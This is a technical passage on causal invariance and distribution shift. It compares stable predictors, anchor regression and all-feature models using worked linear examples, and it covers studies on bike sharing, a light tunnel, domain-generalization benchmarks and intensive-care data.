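People claim that a stable predictor has the lowest worst-case risk, which is the largest expected loss over all the environments considered possible. They also claim that it has a lower loss in the environments where people end up using it. Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose ten new hospitals adopt the heart attack model, and the analyser adds nothing to the enzyme reading in nine of them but adds 4 in the tenth. The predictor that uses both artery narrowing and the enzyme reading, fitted where c = 0, has an error of 0.5 in nine hospitals and 4.5 in the tenth, for an average of 0.9. Artery narrowing alone has an error of 1 in every hospital, so its worst case is better but its average is worse.

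### A worst-case theorem for any invariant set

The theorem of Rojas-Carulla and co-authors, mentioned earlier, is about the first claim. Over the family of all distributions that share the same P(Y | X_S), the predictor based on an invariant set S has the lowest worst-case squared error. Kühne and colleagues extend the result to yes-or-no labels and to other losses, such as log loss. Their proof has three steps:

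1. Take any predictor f and any distribution Q in the family.
2. Build a second distribution that keeps the joint distribution of Y and the features in S, but draws the remaining features independently of them. It has the same P(Y | X_S), so it is also in the family.
3. In the second distribution the remaining features are pure noise, so f cannot do better there than the predictor based on S. That predictor has the same error in both distributions, because its inputs and the label have not changed.

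Therefore, if the predictor based on S has a given error in one environment, f has at least as large an error in some environment in the family. In the heart attack example, the second distribution corresponds to a hospital whose laboratory mixes up the blood samples, so each patient gets another patient's enzyme reading.

The theorem doesn't help in choosing S, because the family depends on S. In the linear example with three features, the theorem applies to both {X₁}, which has error 1, and {X₁, X₃}, which has error 1/2. The family for {X₁} includes hospitals where the scan X₃ is unrelated to the muscle damage, but such hospitals cannot occur if every hospital performs the scan in the same way. In that case, a researcher who chose {X₁} because of the theorem would double the error to guard against an impossible shift.

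### When the stable blanket has the lowest worst-case risk

Kühne and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the possible environments first. The environment can change the mechanisms of the variables it has arrows into, and nothing else. We already know that the stable blanket predicts at least as well as any function that avoids the intervened children of Y and their descendants. The open question is whether a predictor that does use those features can have a lower worst-case risk. It cannot if two conditions hold:

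- For every possible environment, there is another in which all the intervened children of Y take random values unrelated to anything else, while the other mechanisms stay as they were.
- Every child of Y that is downstream of an intervened child is itself an intervened child.

Under the first condition, the intervened children are useless for predicting Y in at least one environment. Under the second, none of those children's descendants carries information about Y by another route. So in that environment, the best prediction from all the features is the stable blanket's prediction. Its error is the same as before the change because nothing in the stable blanket is downstream of the variables that changed.

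The predictor from all three features, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3, has an error of 1/3 where c = 0, compared with 1/2 for the stable blanket. If the analyser breaks and returns random readings with their usual variance of 3, the three-feature predictor's error rises to 1, while the stable blanket's stays at 1/2. For the theorem to apply, a broken analyser must be possible, but most hospitals don't need to have one. Kühne and colleagues also prove a version for environments that only approach this extreme, such as hospitals with increasingly noisy analysers.

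They consider the conditions plausible when the effects of a health outcome are separate sensor readings, or questionnaires that patients fill in themselves, and changing one does not affect the others. A follow-up test that doctors order only after a high enzyme reading would violate the second condition. The test result depends on both the heart attack and the enzyme reading, though the mechanism that produces it may be the same in every environment.

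The earlier example with two laboratories, one always right and the other wrong with probability p, shows what can then go wrong. The environment acts directly on the choice of laboratory X₂, a child of Y, but not on the test result X₁, which is a child of Y and downstream of X₂. The stable blanket is empty, so its predictor always gives 1/2, and its mean squared error (called the Brier score for probability predictions) is 1/4.

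The interventional predictor treats the first laboratory's result as certain and gives the second's a probability of 1 − p. For patients sent to the first laboratory, its error is zero. For the others, the result is right with probability 1 − p, which gives an error of p², and wrong with probability p, which gives an error of (1 − p)². The average is

(1 − p)p² + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

If a hospital sends a share q of its patients to the second laboratory, the total error is q·p(1 − p). However the doctors pick the patients, this is at most p(1 − p), which is below 1/4. The excluded features improve the prediction in every environment, so neither claim for the stable blanket holds here. Choosing the laboratory at random does not change this, because the result is informative whichever laboratory produced it.

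For squared error with a numerical label, Kühne and colleagues prove that every graph that violates the second condition has some model in which the stable blanket does not have the lowest worst-case risk. Every graph also has some model in which it does, such as one where the label's parents completely determine the label. So when a graph violates the second condition, the graph alone is not enough to tell whether the stable blanket has the lowest worst-case risk for a particular problem.

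Even when the stable blanket has the lowest worst-case risk, another predictor may do better if the worst environment doesn't occur. In the earlier example with a control sample, the difference between the enzyme reading and the control predicts the damage as long as one analyser shifts both. Suppose the analyser lowers both readings by 1, and the only other possible environment replaces the enzyme reading with noise. The predictor based on the difference has an error of 2/3 in the first environment and 4/3 in the second, while always predicting 0 has an error of 1 in both. If somebody picks the environment to make the difference-based predictions low, they pick the first, because the average prediction is 0 there and 1/3 in the second. The predictor based on the difference then has the lower error, even though its worst-case error is higher.

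All these results compare exact conditional averages. A rule fitted to data only approximates those averages, and a new environment can contain more of the cases where the approximation is poor. In a nonlinear simulation, Kühne and colleagues increased the training sample from 1,000 to 50,000 cases. The errors of the predictors using the parents or the stable blanket then varied less with intervention strength, but the predictor using all the features remained sensitive to it.

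### Bounded shifts and anchor regression

A broken analyser is an extreme case, and a modeller may know that no analyser is ever off by more than a certain amount. It then pays to keep some of the unstable signal. In the linear example with two features, consider a predictor that puts weight w on the enzyme reading and 1 − w on artery narrowing. Its error in a hospital with shift c is

1 − 2w + w²(2 + c²)

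A weight of w reduces the error by 2w and increases it by an amount that grows with w², so the reduction is larger when w is small and positive. Some positive weight therefore lowers the error in every permitted hospital, whatever the bound on c. If |c| can be at most C, the weight with the lowest worst-case error is 1/(2 + C²). Zero is the best weight only when the shifts have no bound.

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and co-authors published in 2021, turns this into a fitting method. It splits each prediction error into the average error of its hospital and the rest, and gives the hospital averages a weight of γ:

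(mean squared error within hospitals) + γ × (mean squared hospital average)

If v is the variance of c across the training hospitals, this equals (1 − w)² + w² + γvw² in the example, which is smallest at w = 1/(2 + γv). Setting γ = 1 gives the pooled predictor, and a very large γ gives a predictor that uses effectively only X₁. For values of γ between these, the method gives the linear predictor with the lowest worst-case error for shifts of up to √(γv). When v = 1, γ = 9 protects against shifts up to three times as large as is typical in training.

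| Largest shift allowed for (C) | Weight on X₂ | Error at c = 0 | Error at c = C | X₁ alone is better when \|c\| exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 14.2 |

If the modeller sets the bound C too low, the shift can exceed it by up to 41% before X₁ alone becomes better. The benefit is small, though, when the modeller has to allow for large shifts. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that anchor regression gives a stable predictor in the limit of unbounded shifts. Anchor regression's guarantee covers amounts added to a variable, but not a change in how strongly the label affects a feature, such as the reversal of colour and label in the coloured digits.

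American credit scoring reached a similar compromise in a case that Kühne and colleagues describe. Credit records include accounts that a person may use without being liable for the debt, typically a family member's credit card. A good history on such an account helps predict repayment. Companies began selling applicants a place on a stranger's well-kept account, which raises the score without changing how the applicant repays. Brevoort and co-authors estimate that one added account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers into a higher credit segment. In 2007, FICO, which develops credit scores, announced that its next model would ignore these accounts. After warnings that this might break a rule protecting married applicants, FICO gave the accounts less weight instead. Ignoring them would have had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy, but it would have made predictions significantly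 less accurate for people with at most two accounts of their own.

### Average error when the new environment is uncertain

Whether stable predictors do better in new environments depends largely on how far those environments usually are from the old ones. Subbaswamy and colleagues studied this in a linear simulation where the strength λ of the label's effect on one feature varies between environments and equals 5 in training. The stable predictor had the same error at every λ. A predictor that used all the features did better than the stable one in an interval around 5, but quickly became much worse outside it.

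They then drew new values of λ from normal distributions centred on 5, with increasing standard deviation σ. They measured regret, the gap between a predictor's error and the lowest error possible in that environment. The unstable predictor had lower average regret when σ was below 3.1, which was the case for about two thirds of the distributions they tried. However, its largest error over 1,000 draws was higher than the stable predictor's at every σ.

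A version with a single feature is easy to check by hand. Let X := λY + N, where Y and N have variance 1. The stable predictor ignores X and has an error of 1. The rule fitted at λ = 5 predicts 5x/26, and its error averaged over the draws is

1/26 + 25σ²/676

This is 0.37 for σ = 3 and reaches 1 only at σ = 5.1. If the association reverses completely, to λ = −5, the error is 3.9. With σ = 3, fewer than one draw of λ in 2,000 is that low, so such a reversal hardly affects the average error, but it does determine the worst case.

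Ignoring an unstable feature also increases error most where its association with the label is strongest. In the same example, a predictor given λ would have an error of 1/(1 + λ²), which approaches zero as λ grows in either direction. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore tried adding unstable features back to a stable predictor one at a time, as long as this lowered the average error over the assumed distribution of environments. For σ below 3.3, the resulting predictor had the same high worst-case error as the unstable predictor. The accuracy of the assumed distribution limits how well this procedure can work.

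They found the same trade-off in 17,379 hourly records from a bike-sharing scheme. The label was the square root of the number of rentals, and the features were temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. The four seasons were the environments. A search for invariant sets returned humidity and wind speed. The researchers trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on one season at a time and tested them on the others.

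| Mean squared error | All four features | Humidity and wind speed |
|---|---|---|
| Median, same season | 37 | 41 |
| Average, other seasons | 51 | 58 |
| Range, other seasons | 105 | 35 |

The stable model avoided the worst failures but had a higher average error in new seasons. The search for the stable set used held-out data from all four seasons, including those later used as new environments, which should have favoured the stable model. However, this set probably does not meet the theory's premises. It leaves out temperature, which presumably affects whether people cycle. Seasons may also change the number of rentals directly, through daylight and holidays.

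### A physical test with 49 environments

Kühne and colleagues ran a more controlled test on a light tunnel, a laboratory device that Gamella and co-authors built for checking causal methods. Red, green and blue lamps light the tunnel, and an infrared and a visible-light sensor measure the light at each of three positions. The label is whether the infrared reading at the first position exceeds 12,500. The features are the three lamp settings and the four sensor readings from the second and third positions.

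The environment affects the readings at the third position through a small infrared lamp and a polarising filter, whose settings depend on the label. These readings are therefore colliding features. In the training environments, the third infrared reading tends to be high when the label is 1, but other settings can reverse this relationship.

The researchers trained random forests on 10,000 observations from each of three environments. They then simulated an opponent who chose the new environment from a list of 49 to make the average prediction low. In successive tests, the opponent was limited to the 1, 2, 5, 12 or 24 environments closest to a reference setting. The opponent could lower the average prediction much only when the predictor used all seven features. This predictor also had the largest error when the opponent had many environments to choose from.

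The graph suggested by the device's published description turned out to be wrong. In that graph, the lamp settings alone are the stable blanket, and readings at different positions are independent once the lamp settings are known. Tests on the training data rejected this independence in most cases. The researchers suspect a hidden common cause, such as background light. With that cause in the graph, the readings from the second position are also safe to use, and adding them reduced the error.

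Stabilized classification, a version of stabilized regression for yes-or-no labels, found this larger set without a graph. It tested all 128 subsets of the features, and only the subset containing the lamp settings and the second position's readings passed both the invariance test and the accuracy threshold. When the opponent could choose from at least five environments, stabilized classification tied for the lowest error with the predictor based on the corrected graph.

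This is good evidence that an invariance search can work on physical measurements and can even correct a mistaken graph. It is weaker evidence about how often unstable features cause problems elsewhere, because the researchers built the unstable association into the experiment. The environments available to the opponent were also fairly mild. It could not use the 25 most distant ones, all of which reverse the lamp's or the filter's dependence on the label. Only five of the 24 it could use reverse either dependence, and they do so at the weakest strength.

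### Causal features compared with all features

On datasets that weren't designed to test this question, using all the available features has mostly worked best. Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data. They divided the features into those that clearly cause the label, those that arguably do, effects of the label, and the rest. According to the summary in *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025), models with all the features did better than models with only the causal or arguably causal ones, both in the original environment and in new ones.

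Reddy and colleagues attribute this to hidden confounding, meaning hidden common causes whose distribution differs between environments. For example, a model that predicts which households receive food stamps may lack data on some relevant household characteristics, and those characteristics may be more common in one state than another.

The sedative example shows why extra features then help. Let the hidden severity of the illness be H, and suppose that hospitals now differ in how ill their patients are, by an amount μ, instead of in the doses they give. Let W be a nurse's rating of how ill the patient looks:

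- H := μ + N_H
- X₁ := H + N₁ (dose)
- Y := X₁ + H + N_Y (drowsiness)
- W := H + N_W (rating)

All noise terms have variance 1, and the predictors come from a hospital with μ = 0. The rating improves the prediction in every hospital, even though it does not cause drowsiness and its distribution differs between hospitals.

| Features used | Error in a hospital with severity μ | Error at μ = 0 | Error at μ = 3 |
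|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 3/2 + μ²/4 | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| Dose and one rating | 4/3 + μ²/9 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Dose and five independent ratings | 8/7 + μ²/49 | 1.14 | 1.33 |

The path E → H → Y runs through the severity H, which nobody recorded. No set of recorded features is therefore invariant, and restricting the predictor to the label's recorded causes does not make it stable. Each rating is a proxy, or noisy substitute, for the severity. With more proxies, the predictor gets closer to one that uses the severity itself, which would be stable.

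Reddy and colleagues also give the model summary statistics of each environment, such as the mean and spread of its features. In the sedative example, the average dose in a hospital equals μ, so a predictor that also uses this average has an error of 3/2 in every hospital, even one with no labelled cases. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation, the outcome rises with the feature within each environment but falls with it in the pooled data. The model recovered the correct direction when given summary statistics, and adding a proxy for the hidden cause improved its predictions further. The method would go wrong if hospitals also differed in their dosing policy, because a high average dose could then mean either sicker patients or doctors who prescribe more.

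Hidden confounding is a plausible explanation of the results on the 16 tasks, but the same pattern can arise without it. One reason is that Nastl and Hardt tested causal features, while the best stable predictor often uses effects of the label too. In the linear example with three features, nothing is hidden, yet the predictor with all three has a lower error than X₁ alone until the enzyme reading shifts by 2.45. Its error exceeds that of the stable blanket, {X₁, X₃}, once the shift passes 1.22. A comparison between causes and all features can therefore favour all features even when a stable set would have done better than either.

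Another reason is that the clearly causal group probably omits some real causes, because Nastl and Hardt chose it conservatively. Predictions from one parent without another can be unstable, as in the earlier example with five features. The wider group reduces this risk but may include features that are not causes. Both objections make the comparison a better test of selecting features by their apparent causal role than of invariance, but they don't show that stable predictors would have done better on these tasks.

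### Whether the benchmarks contain the relevant shifts

In image classification, the same debate goes back to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), who built DomainBed from seven existing data sets, each with several environments. They found that ordinary training on pooled data, with carefully chosen settings, did about as well as methods designed for new environments. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports the same pattern for most methods on WILDS, a collection of shifts from real applications. Its own method, which draws on a causal graph, did better than ordinary training on almost all of the WILDS data sets.

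Salaudeen and co-authors (2025) question whether such benchmarks contain shifts that reverse an unstable association. If colour predicts the label in the same direction everywhere, a model that uses colour loses little accuracy and may gain some. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces its own benchmark, makes a similar point about earlier ones. In one WILDS task, the test satellite images were taken several years after the training images, but nothing reverses the associations a model learned in training. Two other popular tests, one on birds and one on hair colour, contain misleading associations but no unseen environments.

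*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) explains the difference by noting that, in standard benchmarks with several environments, environment-specific features such as drawing style do not correlate with the classes. In a causal graph, the environment affects the style but the label does not, so the style is not a collider. A new style may confuse a model, but dropping colliding features cannot help when there are none.

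Colored MNIST is the exception in DomainBed, because its test environment reverses the association between colour and label. A predictor that uses only shape can reach 75% accuracy in that environment. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that, under DomainBed's rules, its own method reached 69.7%, while neither ordinary training nor any listed alternative exceeded 10.5%. The alternatives' low accuracy is surprising, since invariant risk minimization reached 66.9% in the original version of the test.

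A likely reason is how researchers choose a method's settings. If they keep the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, they favour models that rely on colour. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) supports this explanation, because choosing models by whether they satisfied a conditional independence worked better than choosing them by validation accuracy. The paper's method was about as accurate as competing methods on average but more accurate in the worst environment.

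A reversing shift is not enough to make existing methods for new environments work well, however. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested such methods on clinical data with planted misleading associations that were reversed at test time. They clearly beat ordinary training only when the planted association was so extreme that ordinary training relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Even then, they did much worse than ordinary training did on data without the planted association, which is roughly how well a predictor that ignored the association would do. The benchmark critics are therefore right that many comparisons could not have shown an advantage for stable predictors, but where an advantage was possible, most methods achieved only part of it.

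### Intensive care and pretrained models

The largest medical test so far uses anchor regression, not a strictly stable predictor. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) covers 400,000 patients and 10 million observations from nine intensive care databases. It introduces anchor boosting, which applies the same penalty to combinations of decision trees and so allows nonlinear relationships. Rockenschaub and co-authors (2024) had found that many other methods did little better than simple baselines in this setting. The anchor methods improved predictions, especially for the databases that differed most from the training data. This fits the theory of bounded shifts, under which protection helps most when the new environment is far from the old ones.

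In the study, the best use of outside data also depends on how many patients a hospital has of its own. With very few local patients, a model trained only on outside data works best. With more, it is best to refit that model to the local patients. With plenty, a model trained only on local data is best, and the outside data add nothing.

The linear example shows where the first boundary comes from. If the new analyser adds 0.2, the rule from a hospital with c = 0 has an error of 0.51. Re-estimating only the intercept from n labeled local patients gives an error of about 0.5 + 0.5/n, which is lower when n exceeds 50. If the shift is 1, the outside rule's error is 0.75, and three local patients are enough on average. The more a hospital differs from the others, the fewer local patients it needs to get a lower error than a rule designed to work everywhere.

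Large pretrained models now compete with methods trained on a single data set. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes models that take a table of labeled cases as input and predict the labels of new cases without further training. One of them, TabPFN, was trained on millions of synthetic data sets generated from structural causal models. The original version handles up to 1,000 training rows and 100 numerical features.

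Pretraining on causal models does not by itself make such predictions stable. TabPFN approximates Bayesian prediction, so with enough rows from one hospital its output should approach P(Y|X) for that hospital. In the linear example with c = 0, the mean of this distribution is (x₁ + x₂)/2, the same unstable rule that least squares gives. To do better, the model would need rows from several hospitals with each row's hospital marked, or pretraining on data sets in which the new cases come from a different environment than the labeled ones.
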